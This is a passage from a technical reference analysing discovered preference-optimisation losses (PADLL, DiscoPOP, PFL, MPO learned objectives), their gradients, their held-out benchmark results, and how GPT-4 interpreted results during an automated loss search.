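f(βρ) = 0.9 · log(1 + exp(−βρ)) if ρ ≥ 0,

f(βρ) = 0.45 · log(1 + exp(−βρ)) if ρ < 0.

The table gives its height and slope, calculated for this reference.

| βρ | PADLL height | PADLL slope | DPO slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.591 | −0.329 | −0.731 |
| just below 0 | 0.312 | −0.225 | −0.500 |
| 0 | 0.624 | −0.450 | −0.500 |
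| 1 | 0.282 | −0.242 | −0.269 |

The most striking feature of a plot of the loss is the jump at zero, where the loss doubles as βρ increases. A pair just below zero has a lower loss than any pair with βρ between 0 and 0.88, so the plot suggests that training would keep pairs on the wrong side of zero.

This barrier does not affect training. The code turns the test ρ < 0 into a 0 or a 1, and automatic differentiation treats the result as a constant. Each pair therefore gets the slope of its own branch, and both branches slope downwards everywhere. Raising the left branch by 0.312 would close the gap without changing any update. The jump can still affect the logged loss, which may rise when pairs cross zero in the right direction.

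The slope plot shows that PADLL's push on a pair doubles from 0.225 to 0.45 as the pair's ρ turns positive. The loss gets steeper from left to right there, so PADLL is non-convex even with the gap closed, although it has no dip or hump.

The factor of 0.9 hardly matters under AdamW. At the first update every ρ is zero, which the code treats as correct, so PADLL starts in the same direction as DPO. After that, it is essentially DPO with half the weight on pairs whose ρ has become negative. A pair with βρ = −2 gets 3.7 times the weight of a pair with βρ = 2, compared with 7.4 times under DPO.

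Lu and colleagues also write PADLL in a general form that allows any two positive constants, as long as the one for positive ρ is larger. One line of their derivation uses τ for the reduction, which is 0.5, although τ is 0.05 in their other formulas. Of the seven selected losses, only PADLL and CELL had code that needed no correction for β.

### The same doubling inside DiscoPOP

DiscoPOP has a similar step, because the exponential loss it switches to is twice as steep at zero as the logistic loss. This ratio falls toward 1 as the margin grows, whereas PADLL keeps its factor of 2 at every positive margin.

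The two losses look different because DiscoPOP's gate is smooth, so automatic differentiation includes the change in the gate itself in the gradient. If PADLL used DiscoPOP's gate to switch between its two factors, its jump would become a hill, with an uphill slope of about +1.2 at the starting point (calculated for this reference). Treating DiscoPOP's gate as a constant during differentiation would remove that loss's uphill stretch and leave a slope of −0.75 at zero. This small code change would be another way to run the missing ablation, since it keeps the shift in weight but removes the reversed push.

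### PFL

PFL halves a logistic loss on correctly ordered pairs and doubles a hinge loss on the others. The code that earned its score computes

½ · log(1 + exp(−ρ)) if π(chosen) > π(rejected),

2 · max(0, 1 − ρ) otherwise.

At the start of training, the loss has a slope of −2 for a misordered pair and −0.25 for a correctly ordered one, so the misordered pair gets eight times the weight.

PADLL counts a pair as correct if the model has moved towards the chosen response since training began, whereas PFL counts it as correct if the model now gives that response the higher probability. If the rejected response's log-probability is 5 nats higher under the reference model and ρ is 3, PADLL counts the pair as correct, but PFL counts it as wrong because the rejected response is still ahead by 2 nats.

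The choice of test affects a large share of the pairs. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* reports that most preference-tuned models order fewer than 60% of pairs correctly by PFL's test. In one DPO run, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misordered pairs when validation loss was lowest. Under PFL, a pair's branch therefore depends largely on the reference model. It also depends on length. Longer responses tend to have lower total probability, so PFL will often emphasise pairs simply because the chosen answer is longer.

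The code also left out β, which amounts to using a β of 1 instead of 0.05. As a result, the hinge loss already goes flat at a ρ of 1, so the pair in the example stops contributing while the rejected response is still ahead by 4 nats. PFL thus gives extra weight to misordered pairs but usually stops training on them before it corrects their order. The weight on correctly ordered pairs falls almost as fast, to only 0.003 at a ρ of 5, whereas the average held-out ρ in the DPO run described earlier reached 35.

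Lu and colleagues added β after the search. Their detailed formula uses βρ/0.05, which matches the original code at the β used in the search, but their summary table uses plain βρ. A loss coded from the table would switch off at a value of ρ 20 times as large as in the loss they scored.

### Results on held-out tasks

These losses scored nearly the same on MT-Bench, the search benchmark, with PADLL at 7.941, DiscoPOP at 7.916, PFL at 7.900 and DPO at 7.888. They differed much more clearly on the held-out tasks. The table gives win rates in percent with standard errors, and also includes AQL and AQFL (Adaptive Quantile Feedback Loss), another blend of the logistic and hinge losses.

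| Loss | AlpacaEval 2.0, against GPT-4 | AlpacaEval 2.0, against the starting model | Summaries, against human-preferred ones | Summaries, against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PADLL | 14.07 ± 1.04 | 81.10 ± 1.21 | 88.54 ± 1.05 | 55.34 ± 1.52 |
| AQFL | 13.63 ± 1.05 | 79.32 ± 1.23 | 85.03 ± 1.22 | 49.56 ± 1.53 |
| DiscoPOP | 13.21 ± 1.02 | 79.27 ± 1.24 | 87.63 ± 1.10 | 53.46 ± 1.52 |
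| DPO | 11.23 ± 0.97 | 78.72 ± 1.26 | 88.27 ± 1.07 | 54.38 ± 1.52 |
| AQL | 11.11 ± 0.96 | 76.34 ± 1.30 | 81.87 ± 1.32 | 46.00 ± 1.54 |
| PFL | 8.15 ± 0.83 | 68.27 ± 1.44 | 79.84 ± 1.35 | 44.12 ± 1.52 |

PADLL leads DPO by 2.8 points against GPT-4, which is two standard errors of the difference if the results are independent. Its lead over DiscoPOP is well within the noise. Even the lead over DPO is doubtful, because Hugging Face's DPO model scores 14.73% to PADLL's 14.89% once AlpacaEval corrects for length.

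Any gain PADLL makes on dialogue does not carry over to the Reddit summaries, where DPO does about as well as the best loss. PADLL is ahead by 0.3 and 1.0 points in the two comparisons above, and both differences are less than one standard error. With the length correction, DPO leads PADLL by 82.8% to 76.1% against the human-preferred summaries.

PFL's poor results are much harder to attribute to chance. It trails DPO by more than two standard errors against GPT-4 and by nearly five against the human-preferred summaries. Its summaries also lose to the starting model's more often than they win, so training with PFL made the model worse at this task.

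The contrast between PADLL and PFL fits the candidate principle but doesn't isolate its effect, because PFL changes four things at once: the weighting, the test of correctness, the effective β and the loss on misordered pairs. The early cut-off alone could explain a weak model.

### How well the principle fits each loss

The principle can be measured by dividing a pair's weight at a positive margin by its weight at the negative margin of the same size. A loss follows the principle if this ratio is higher than DPO's. The table gives the ratio at two margins, calculated for this reference with β = 0.05. It omits PFL because PFL's weights don't depend on ρ alone.

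| Loss | Ratio at ±0.5 (ρ = ±10) | Ratio at ±2 (ρ = ±40) | Win rate against GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PADLL | 1.21 | 0.27 | 14.07 |
| AQFL | 1.1–1.3 | 0.12–0.13 | 13.63 |
| DiscoPOP | 0.97 | 0.15 | 13.21 |
| DPO | 0.61 | 0.14 | 11.23 |
| AQL | 1.18 | 0.03 | 11.11 |
| DBAQL | 0.57 | 0.11 | 10.68 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | 1.00 | 0 | 10.67 |
| CELL | 0.43 | 0.03 | 10.27 |

(AQFL and DBAQL depend on the batch. The figures for AQFL cover a plausible range of its threshold, and those for DBAQL assume that its logistic term dominates.)

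PADLL and DiscoPOP fit the pattern at both margins. So does CELL, which favours misordered pairs more than DPO does and performs worse. DBAQL also has lower ratios than DPO and a lower win rate, but the difference in ratios is too small to convincingly explain the lower win rate.

AQL and the hinge loss fit the pattern badly. At ±0.5 they follow the principle about as strongly as PADLL and DiscoPOP, but AQL doesn't beat DPO on any measure in the table of held-out results, and the hinge loss doesn't beat it on the same tests. Both stop pushing, or nearly stop, once βρ exceeds 1, so their ratios at ±2 are very low. AQFL is also awkward, because it did well on AlpacaEval even though its ratio at ±2 is slightly below DPO's.

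The ratio at ±2 tracks the results better than the ratio at ±0.5. Across these eight losses, its rank correlation is 0.88 with the win rate against GPT-4 and 0.79 with the win rate against human-preferred summaries. At ±0.5, the correlations are about 0.7 and roughly zero. If the principle holds at all, it seems to concern pairs that have already moved a long way. A loss should keep pushing on those that have moved in the right direction and limit the pull of those that have moved in the wrong one. But this is a hypothesis for new experiments, because it rests on one training run per loss and the margin of 2 was picked for this comparison without a theoretical reason.

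DPO also limits what the principle can explain. DPO's ratio at ±2 is almost the same as DiscoPOP's, and on the summaries DPO matches or beats every other loss except PADLL. Most of the correlation comes from losses that do worse than DPO, so there is better evidence that too little weight on correctly ordered pairs does harm than that extra weight helps.

The published run log includes two more tests. In one, from earlier in the run that produced PADLL, GPT-4 proposed a loss that does nearly the reverse, multiplying the DPO loss by (1 − σ(ρ))². This factor falls to about 0.00004 at a ρ of 5, so pairs that have moved slightly in the right direction contribute almost nothing. The loss scored 7.841 on MT-Bench, only 0.05 below DPO. If correctly ordered pairs were essential to the score, removing them should have lowered it far more.

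The proposal after PADLL subtracted 0.2 nats from ρ and then applied the same formula. This moves βρ by 0.01 and changes the factor only for pairs with ρ between 0 and 0.2, yet the proposal scored 7.613, which is 0.33 below PADLL. That gap is larger than PADLL's 0.05 lead over DPO, so the search score isn't enough to show that halving the weight of misordered pairs helped.

### Later tests of the principle

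Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) applied the principle deliberately in *FocalPO*, a loss designed by hand. They multiply the DPO loss by p^γ, where p = σ(βρ) and γ is 0.05, to reduce the weight of pairs with very negative margins. On AlpacaEval 2.0, FocalPO had a win rate of 49.8% and DPO 47.5% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the rates were 20.1% and 18.6%. A variant that emphasised misordered pairs did worse than DPO.

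FocalPO's change is very mild, however. A pair with a margin of −2 still gets 6.0 times the weight of a pair with a margin of 2, compared with 7.4 times in DPO and 3.7 times in PADLL. At the γ Liu and colleagues use, the weight peaks at a margin of about −2.2 (calculated from their formula), not near zero as they describe. The variant that emphasised misordered pairs changed the weighting far more, raising the ratio between the weights at −2 and 2 to 36. The comparison therefore gives clearer evidence against a strong shift towards misordered pairs than for a slight shift away from them.

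FocalPO also mixes the two tests of correctness. To motivate the loss, the paper cites the finding that DPO rarely corrects misordered pairs, which is based on the model's own ordering, the test PFL uses. But FocalPO sets its weights by βρ, as PADLL does, so it can reduce the weight of a pair that the model already orders correctly if the margin has shrunk since training began.

One reason to give misordered pairs less weight is that many of them may be close calls. In the film-review data, once the misprinted averages are swapped, the pairs to the left of DiscoPOP's dip had much smaller reward gaps than those to the right of its hump. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama 3 model with DPO on three sets of 5,000 pairs, grouped by the difference between the two responses' quality scores. Sets with larger differences produced better models.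 They also found that about half the pairs in a 7,000-pair Argilla dataset, apparently the one used in the 2024 search, had scores less than one point apart.

But these close pairs are still useful. Pang and colleagues got better results by training on their chosen responses with ordinary supervised learning than by discarding the pairs. This suggests that comparing two similar responses causes the problem, and that the better response is still a good example to imitate. A loss that depends only on ρ can't train on the better response alone, because it always raises one response relative to the other.

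The sign of ρ is also a crude substitute for the size of the difference in quality. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) gives an example with two pairs under a logistic loss. The first has a reward gap of 10 and a scaled margin near zero, and the second has a reward gap of 0.01 and a scaled margin of −2.5. The logistic loss gives the second pair nearly twice the weight of the first. PADLL's factors would make the two weights almost equal, at 0.42 and 0.45, even though the first pair's reward gap is a thousand times the second's.

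The right balance may also depend on model size. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) ranks pairs by validation loss and drops the harder half, which beats training on all the data. Flipping the labels of the hardest 40% helps only marginally, so most of these pairs are probably not simple labelling errors. Larger models benefit from harder pairs, so a factor of one half that suits a 7-billion-parameter model could be too low for a larger one.

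*AutoPref* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a newer automated search, seems at first to contradict the principle. It used a language model to design preference losses for routing and scheduling problems, where the exact cost of each solution shows which of two is better. For the travelling salesman problem, the discovered loss gives its largest gradients to misordered and nearly tied pairs. On 100-city problems, its average gap to the optimal route was 0.088%, compared with 0.174% for a standard logistic preference loss.

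A logistic loss already gives misordered pairs more weight, though, and the discovered loss reduces that imbalance by shrinking the scaled margin when the cost gap is large. Shrinking a margin of ±2 to ±1, for instance, would reduce the misordered pair's weight from 7.4 times that of the correctly ordered pair to 2.7 times. The loss also caps the margin in both directions, so an extremely misordered pair contributes no gradient through the logistic term. Compared with a plain logistic loss on the same scale, the formula that Gu and colleagues found therefore puts less emphasis on misordered pairs, as PADLL does, even though its setting has no labelling errors.

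## Learned objectives read through their gradients

Some discovered preference losses come without a formula. In *Learning Loss Landscapes in Preference Optimization*, Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024) built candidate objectives from small neural networks, tuned the networks on a simulated robot, and then plotted the gradients to see what the search had produced. They call the family Mirror Preference Optimization (MPO) and published the final version at NeurIPS in 2025. PADLL and DiscoPOP shift some weight towards pairs that the model already orders correctly, and the best MPO objectives shift much more.

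### From a mirror map to a preference loss

MPO starts from the same problem as DPO, which is to maximise the average reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the reference model. DPO's penalty is the KL divergence, while MPO allows any Bregman divergence, a family that includes KL. Each Bregman divergence is defined by a convex function h of the model's probabilities, called the mirror map. The divergence of π from π_ref is the height of h at π above the plane tangent to h at π_ref.

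Alfano and colleagues build h from a single increasing function u, which acts on one probability at a time. If u is the logarithm, the penalty is the KL divergence again. If u is a straight line, the penalty is the squared distance between the two sets of probabilities. Solving for the reward as in DPO gives

r(y) = β · [u(π(y)) − u(π_ref(y))] + a constant for the prompt.

The constant cancels in the difference between the two responses' rewards, and training maximises an outer function g of this difference. The objective is DPO when u = log and g = log σ, and in general −g is the loss curve f from earlier sections. Alfano and colleagues require g to be increasing and prove that the optimum then favours the response most raters prefer. They don't require f to be convex.

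This version needs a round of supervised training beforehand to produce the reference model, so they call it two-step MPO. One-step MPO drops the reference model and adds a term that rewards imitating the chosen response:

maximise ψ(π(chosen)) + λ · g(u(π(chosen)) − u(π(rejected))).

If ψ is the logarithm, the first term is the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) objective on the chosen responses. ORPO, a published method that uses no reference model, is the case where u is the log-odds and g is log σ.

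The networks for ψ and u have one hidden layer of 126 units. Their weights can't be negative and their activation functions (powers, roots, logarithms, exponentials and a few others) only increase, so their outputs can only increase too. The design comes from *Learning mirror maps in policy mirror descent* (Alfano, Towers and colleagues, 2024), which learned mirror maps for simple grid worlds in ordinary reinforcement learning. The learned map beat the standard one in every grid world tested, although it had the worst theoretical error bound of the maps compared. The bound was therefore a poor guide to performance, which is one argument for searching for a map.

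### A search on a three-legged ant

Training a language model for every candidate would have taken too much compute, so Alfano and colleagues used the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. The starting agent can already walk forwards and must learn to do so without using one of its legs. It scores about 1,700 on this new task because using that leg brings large penalties, while a target agent trained directly on the task scores 3,900. As in language-model fine-tuning, a capable model has to adopt a different style, but the simulator computes the true reward, so no GPT-4 judge is needed.

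The training data are 1,280 pairs of trajectories, each 1,000 steps long. A simulated judge compares the true rewards of each pair and picks a winner according to the Bradley–Terry model. There are three kinds of dataset:

- In the clean dataset, every pair has one trajectory from the target agent and one from the starting agent.
- In the noisy datasets, the pairs are of the same kind, but each label flips with a probability of 10%, 20% or 30%.
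- In the mixed-quality dataset, a random draw decides which agent supplies each trajectory. About a quarter of the pairs contain two good trajectories, half contain one of each, and a quarter contain two bad ones.

Mixed-quality data mainly harms imitation, because even the chosen trajectory shows the wrong gait in a quarter of the pairs. Flipped labels also harm the comparison, because the objective then makes a good trajectory less likely and a bad one more likely.

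The search method, evolution strategies, needs only the final score of each trained agent. It adds random noise to the networks' weights, trains one agent with the altered objective and another with the opposite alteration, and moves the weights towards whichever did better. For the ant, the search ran for 256 generations with a population of 256. At one agent per member, that is 65,536 training runs for each objective, whereas Lu and colleagues tried about 100 losses in total. The scores are also less noisy than MT-Bench's, because each reported result is an average over 25 trained agents.

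### CPO and DPO again

When Alfano and colleagues fixed the outer function at log σ and let the search choose the rest, it kept returning to known methods. In the two-step class, it recovered DPO. The recovered objectives score almost the same as hand-made DPO on every dataset, for example 3,190 and 3,082 at 10% noise. In the one-step class, it always found a variant of CPO (contrastive preference optimization), which adds an imitation term to a logistic preference loss:

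α · log π(chosen) + λ · log σ(β log π(chosen) − β log π(rejected)).

DPO's KL penalty therefore did about as well as any other Bregman divergence the search found, and the gains came from changing g. This result is useful for reading loss curves because g is the part of MPO that corresponds to the curve.

The constants α and β depended on the dataset. A 2025 version of the paper reports a low α and a high β for noisy data and the opposite for mixed-quality data, and says this confirms that imitation protects against noise. But α is the weight on imitation, so a low α on noisy data would suggest the reverse. The scores support the explanation but not the reported constants. At 30% noise, the variant found on mixed-quality data collapses to −3,967, much as SimPO, which has no imitation term, falls to −3,828. The variant found on noisy data still scores well. The descriptions of the constants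 were probably swapped.

### What the gradient plots show

When the search could also vary g, it no longer returned a recognisable method. Alfano and colleagues then plotted the size of the gradient for different log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected trajectories. They overlaid dots for pairs sampled during training, with lighter dots for later pairs. Unlike a curve drawn from a formula, the plots show which parts of the objective the data reach, and when.

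ORPO and SimPO have large gradients where the rejected trajectory is more likely than the chosen one. Their gradients fall to zero in the opposite corner, where the chosen trajectory is more likely. The dots show that training with these methods stops lowering the probability of the rejected trajectories, and Alfano and colleagues attribute the lower scores to this.

The learned objectives' gradients keep growing in that corner. The objective found at 30% noise has almost no preference gradient while the rejected trajectory is likelier, so only the imitation term acts on such pairs. Once the chosen trajectory is likelier, the preference gradient dominates and grows with the margin. The gradient of the objective found on mixed-quality data grows in the same way but is also large on misordered pairs.

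The difference makes sense given the data. With 30% of labels flipped, imitation still pulls the agent towards the target behaviour, because most chosen trajectories show it. The agent then tends to rank correctly labelled pairs the right way round and flipped pairs the wrong way round, so ignoring misordered pairs removes most of the bad comparisons. With mixed-quality data, the labels are mostly right, so a misordered pair is worth correcting. Like the losses that statisticians derived for label noise, the objective for noisy data ignores pairs with very negative margins. But those losses also let the gradient fade at very positive margins, while this one does the opposite.

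The growing gradient also makes this loss non-convex across the whole right side, whereas DiscoPOP is non-convex only around its dip and hump.

### A formula that disagrees with the plot

The final version's appendix does give simplified formulas for the two learned objectives. Let d be log π(chosen) − log π(rejected). This is the model's own ordering, the one PFL uses, and not ρ, because one-step MPO has no reference model. Besides an imitation term with weight 0.82, the objectives contain

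- for mixed-quality data: 1.7d + 0.33d² + 0.36d³,
- for 30% noise: max(1.39d², 0.12d).

The appendix presents both as losses, but they make sense only as quantities to maximise. The table shows how strongly each one pushes the margin up, alongside a logistic loss with β = 1 (calculated for this reference). A negative number means the objective pushes the margin down.

| d | Logistic | Mixed-quality | 30% noise, as printed | 30% noise, with a flat left side |
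|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.99 | 25.4 | −13.9 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 2.1 | −2.8 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 32.0 | 13.9 | 13.9 |
| 35 | about 0 | 1,348 | 97 | 97 |

The mixed-quality formula matches the plot. It pushes upwards everywhere, most weakly near zero and harder further away in either direction. The noise formula can't be right as printed. For negative d, it would push misordered pairs further down, and harder the worse they are, although Alfano and colleagues describe the preference term as inactive there. It would also make g fall and then rise, but g has to be increasing. A symbol was probably lost. One of the networks' activation functions is the square of the positive part of its input, which is zero for every negative value. Replacing d² with this function makes the left side flat, as the last column shows, and the formula then agrees with the description.

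Gradient plots need to show the sign as well as the size. A plot of the absolute size couldn't have exposed this error by itself, because a push of −13.9 and one of +13.9 look the same. Such a plot of DiscoPOP would show a moderately strong gradient at the starting point but not that it points backwards.

The gradient's sign can also be checked before training. In Gu and colleagues' search for routing and scheduling losses, every candidate first had to pass several automatic tests. One test swaps the preferred and the less-preferred solution and requires the gradients on their log-probabilities to change sign. The printed noise formula would fail this test at every margin except zero, but DiscoPOP would fail only where ρ is between 1.44 and 2.37 nats from zero (again calculated for this reference). Closer to zero, DiscoPOP's gradient points the wrong way whichever response is labelled as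 preferred, so the signs do reverse and it passes the test as described. Detecting the hump would require a second test, that the chosen response's probability goes up when ρ is zero.

### How much the free shape adds

The table gives average scores on the ant task. Alfano and colleagues tuned the hand-made methods separately for each dataset but kept the learned objectives' settings fixed.

| Objective | Clean | Mixed quality | 10% noise | 20% noise | 30% noise |
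|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only (SFT) | 3,287 | 2,344 | 2,733 | 2,345 | 2,049 |
| DPO | 3,528 | 2,766 | 3,082 | 2,530 | 1,519 |
| CPO | 3,450 | 2,322 | 2,967 | 2,427 | 2,000 |
| SimPO | 3,683 | 3,117 | 2,314 | 118 | −3,828 |
| One-step MPO, g = log σ, found at 10% noise | 3,789 | 3,210 | 3,813 | 3,280 | 3,279 |
| One-step MPO, free g, found on mixed quality | 3,560 | 3,627 | 3,371 | 3,230 | 2,681 |
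| One-step MPO, free g, found at 30% noise | 3,931 | 3,244 | 3,834 | 3,735 | 3,417 |

At 30% noise, the best learned objective scores 3,417. The best hand-made method is plain imitation, which ignores the rejected trajectories and scores 2,049. DPO leaves the agent worse than before training. On clean data, the learned objective matches the target agent.

Most of this gain doesn't seem to depend on the unusual gradients. At 30% noise, the CPO variant with a logistic curve reaches 3,279, which is 90% of the way from 2,049 to 3,417. The remaining 138 points are little more than one standard error of the difference. The free shape has a clear advantage only at 20% noise, where it leads by 455 points, and on mixed-quality data, where the objective found for that setting leads by about 400.

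The CPO variant's result is hard to interpret. Its scores at 20% and 30% noise are nearly identical, with the same standard error of 83, which would be surprising for two different datasets and may be a copying error. Ordinary CPO, tuned for the same data, also scored only 2,000. Either the learned objective is CPO with other constants and the hyperparameter search missed them by a wide margin, or the approximation leaves out something important.

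The final paper also tests a judge that errs more often when two trajectories have similar rewards. The results did not differ significantly from those with randomly flipped labels. In the clean and noisy datasets, though, every pair compares a good agent with a bad one, so the test may contain few of the near-ties that make real preference labels doubtful.

### Losses that keep pushing

Alfano and colleagues drew a simple principle from the plots: an objective should not go flat once the chosen trajectory is likelier than the rejected one. Three hand-made losses allow a fairly direct test, because they differ mainly in where they stop. RRHF stops pushing as soon as the chosen trajectory is ahead. SLiC-HF stops once it is ahead by a margin δ. The third, which Alfano and colleagues call Linear Preference Optimization (LPO), never stops. It maximises

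λ · log π(chosen) − log π(rejected),

which is SLiC-HF with an infinite δ.

| Loss | Stops at | Clean | Mixed quality | 10% noise | 20% noise | 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF | 0 | 2,789 | 2,245 | 1,730 | 749 | 330 |
| SLiC-HF | δ | 3,255 | 2,478 | 2,329 | 1,964 | 1,135 |
| LPO | never | 3,774 | 2,841 | 3,617 | 2,705 | 1,569 |

The score rises with the stopping point on all five datasets. LPO's lead over SLiC-HF is more than four standard errors on the first three datasets and less than two on those with 20% and 30% noise. This comparison is much closer to an ablation than anything in the DiscoPOP experiments.

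A gradient that never vanishes is not enough to make a loss good. LPO clearly beats every other hand-designed method only at 10% noise. SimPO and IPO do better than LPO on mixed-quality data, and at 30% noise LPO falls well below plain imitation. Its linear loss gives flipped pairs the same weight as correct ones, which the objective learned at 30% noise avoids.

SimPO also delays the point at which the loss stops pushing a pair apart. It subtracts a target margin γ from the input of a logistic curve, which shifts the curve to the right. With γ = 10, a pair keeps at least half the maximum weight until its scaled margin reaches 10. Alfano and colleagues used this high value on a second task, in which a one-legged robot called Hopper learns from scratch, because lower values limited SimPO's performance. On Hopper's mixed-quality data, which came from agents scoring 2,100 and 900, SimPO scored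 1,460, compared with 1,078 for CPO and 1,039 for ORPO. They call SimPO the only method that clearly beat the weaker agent there, but IPO scored higher in their results, at 1,606. IPO's squared loss stops pushing at a fixed target and pushes the margin back down if it goes past. A loss may therefore only need to keep pushing until the margin is large, rather than forever.

### Moving the principle to language models

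Rafailov and colleagues found that removing DPO's fading weight can make a language model degenerate, so a linear loss is risky. For the 2025 version, Alfano and colleagues therefore hand-wrote a limited form of LPO, Constrained Linear Preference Optimization (CoLPO), with a cutoff at 5. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model for three passes over the preference dataset used in the DiscoPOP search. A Llama 3.3 model compared its AlpacaEval answers with GPT-4's. Win rates are in percent, with standard errors.

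| Loss | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLPO | 31.94 ± 1.65 | 24.01 ± 0.21 | 2,391 |
| CPO | 25.96 ± 1.54 | 21.07 ± 0.25 | 1,623 |
| ORPO | 24.47 ± 1.52 | 19.25 ± 0.29 | 1,679 |
| SLiC-HF | 16.77 ± 1.32 | 13.18 ± 0.28 | 3,016 |

CoLPO leads CPO by 6 points, or 2.6 standard errors. Its answers are almost 50% longer than CPO's, and correcting for length cuts the lead to 2.9 points. The remaining lead is still far outside the reported error, but that error reflects only variation between test questions, not between training runs.

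The comparison is weak evidence for the principle. SLiC-HF had the same cutoff as CoLPO but came last, so the cutoff can't explain the difference between them. All four losses also used the same β and learning rate, although losses with such different slopes would probably do best at different settings. The comparison also omits DPO. The published version of the work includes another hand-built objective for language models, TA-MPO, so there too a person applied the lesson from the robot to language models.

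### Whether the learned networks would transfer

Using the learned objectives directly would have been a more obvious test, and the first version of the paper, from November 2024, reported some success with it. Alfano and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on mixed-quality data with an objective learned on Hopper, and it beat ORPO. The outer function in that version was always log σ, so the preference term flattened out at large margins whatever the networks learned.

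The 2025 comparison on language models doesn't include any of the objectives learned with a free g. These objectives might not transfer well, because the search leaves parts of their shape undetermined. Evolution strategies adjust a network only through the scores of trained agents, and parts of the curve that no pair reaches don't affect those scores. The only constraint on the network in those parts is that it must increase.

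The simplified formulas give an idea of how much this could matter. Two language-model responses can easily differ by tens of nats in log-probability. At a d of 35, the mixed-quality objective pushes almost 800 times as hard as at zero, so a few well-ordered pairs could drown out the rest of the batch. On the ant, gradient clipping capped each update and each batch held only two pairs, which limited the damage a steep curve could do. A loss tuned under those conditions may rely on them. (These doubts about transfer are an inference made for this reference.)

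A discovered formula has some advantage over a network at margins that never came up in the search. DiscoPOP's behaviour at those margins follows from its code, and its tails are well behaved because both of its components were standard losses, whereas a network's behaviour there is a by-product of its activation functions.

### Learned mirror maps for reasoning

Later work also tried learned maps on language models, though without preference pairs. Yuan, Khandoga and Sankarapu (2026), in *Beyond KL Divergence*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and programming problems. For each problem the model writes eight answers, and training favours those that score above the group's average. A penalty, normally the KL divergence, keeps the model near its starting point. Yuan and colleagues replaced it with other Bregman divergences.

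Their hand-designed alternative, ProbL2, is half the squared distance between the two models' token probabilities. The learned alternative uses a 126-unit network like MPO's, with 380 parameters. Evolution strategies tuned it with a population of 12 over 15 rounds, or 180 training runs. They tried each penalty with two training methods, Dr. GRPO and GSPO. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three seeds. They trained the models on GSM8K (school mathematics) and MBPP (short Python programs), while HumanEval tests the MBPP-trained models on new programming problems.

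| Test and training method | KL penalty or standard method | ProbL2 | Random network | Evolved network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Dr. GRPO | 81.2 | 86.7 | 85.1 | 85.5 |
| GSM8K, GSPO | 80.7 | 83.6 | 85.3 | 85.6 |
| MBPP, Dr. GRPO | 59.8 | 60.2 | 60.1 | 60.8 |
| MBPP, GSPO | 57.6 | 58.3 | 57.9 | 58.0 |
| HumanEval, Dr. GRPO | 62.1 | 62.1 | 59.5 | 60.7 |
| HumanEval, GSPO | 51.6 | 53.0 | 50.2 | 51.0 |

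The learned maps don't consistently beat the hand-designed divergence. ProbL2 is ahead of the evolved network in four of the six rows, though some of the gaps are within the variation between seeds. The evolved network wins by 2 points on GSM8K with GSPO and by 0.6 on MBPP with Dr. GRPO. On HumanEval it does slightly worse than the standard methods, so its advantage on MBPP did not carry over to new problems.

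On GSM8K, the random networks deliver over 90% of the evolved networks' improvement without any search. Yuan and colleagues conclude that random initialisation is good enough for most purposes, and that evolution mainly makes results more consistent between seeds. They describe the maps as adapting during training, but according to their appendix the networks' parameters stay fixed in each run. A random map is therefore just an arbitrary penalty, and it is odd that it improves mathematical reasoning by 4 points.

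All the alternatives may have helped mostly because their penalties were weaker, which left the model freer to change, rather than because of their shapes. The KL penalty had a coefficient of 0.01 and the alternatives one of 0.0001. For small changes in a token's probability, that makes ProbL2 at least 100 times weaker than the KL penalty. The random networks are weaker still, probably by a factor of thousands, if their parameters started at the appendix's typical size of 0.01. Both estimates were calculated for this reference. The baselines don't include a run with a much smaller KL coefficient or with no penalty, and either would show whether the shape of the divergence contributed anything.

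## Whether a person could have derived the same principles

Yuan and colleagues' random networks did nearly as well on school mathematics as their evolved ones, so a good score doesn't prove that a learned shape has a reason behind it. A design principle needs more support than a high-scoring curve and an explanation that fits it.

### A standard for a recovered principle

A discovered loss has yielded a principle if the explanation passes three tests.

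1. One can state it without the curve. "Give less weight to pairs whose labels are probably wrong" is a claim about data and training, while "add a hump near zero" only describes a plot.
2. It predicts how other losses behave, including losses that nobody looked at when formulating it.
3. A loss built from it, without copying the discovered formula, works.

The noise theory behind SymPO and Hölder-DPO does fairly well on all three, since it predicts which curves will tolerate flipped labels, and the losses built on it did tolerate them.

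The second test is the hardest for an explanation made after the search, because someone who already knows that a loss did well can usually find a merit in its shape. DiscoPOP and the annealed logistic-hinge loss have almost the same dip and hump. GPT-4 attributed the annealed loss's poor score to an overly aggressive transition, while the researchers suggested that DiscoPOP's non-convex stretch might act as a helpful curriculum. If the scores had been reversed, each explanation could have been given for the other loss.

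A reason recorded before training doesn't have this problem, although it can still be wrong. GPT-4 had to give a reason with every proposal, so the 2024 search offers an unusual chance to compare reasons with results.

### What GPT-4 wrote before each run

Nearly all the ingredients were textbook techniques. In the published run log, GPT-4 named the margin of support vector machines, focal loss (an object-detection loss that stresses hard examples), temperature scaling, label smoothing and the triplet loss used to learn embeddings. GPT-4 also used known techniques in the image-classification experiment. Lu and colleagues describe how it began with a label-smoothed loss, tuned it, tried a variant of squared error, and then combined the two, which improved the results further.

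Sakana AI wrote that the recorded thoughts show "an intelligent thought and composition process". The log supports the claim about composition, but GPT-4 interpreted its results much less well. It wrote that a sum of the logistic and hinge losses, which scored 7.738, had slightly outperformed the plain logistic loss, which had scored higher, at 7.888. It also wrote that its first proposal, at 7.709, had beaten the hinge and squared losses, which had scored 7.881 and 7.840. In total, it described six losses as encouraging although all of them had done worse than the plain logistic loss.

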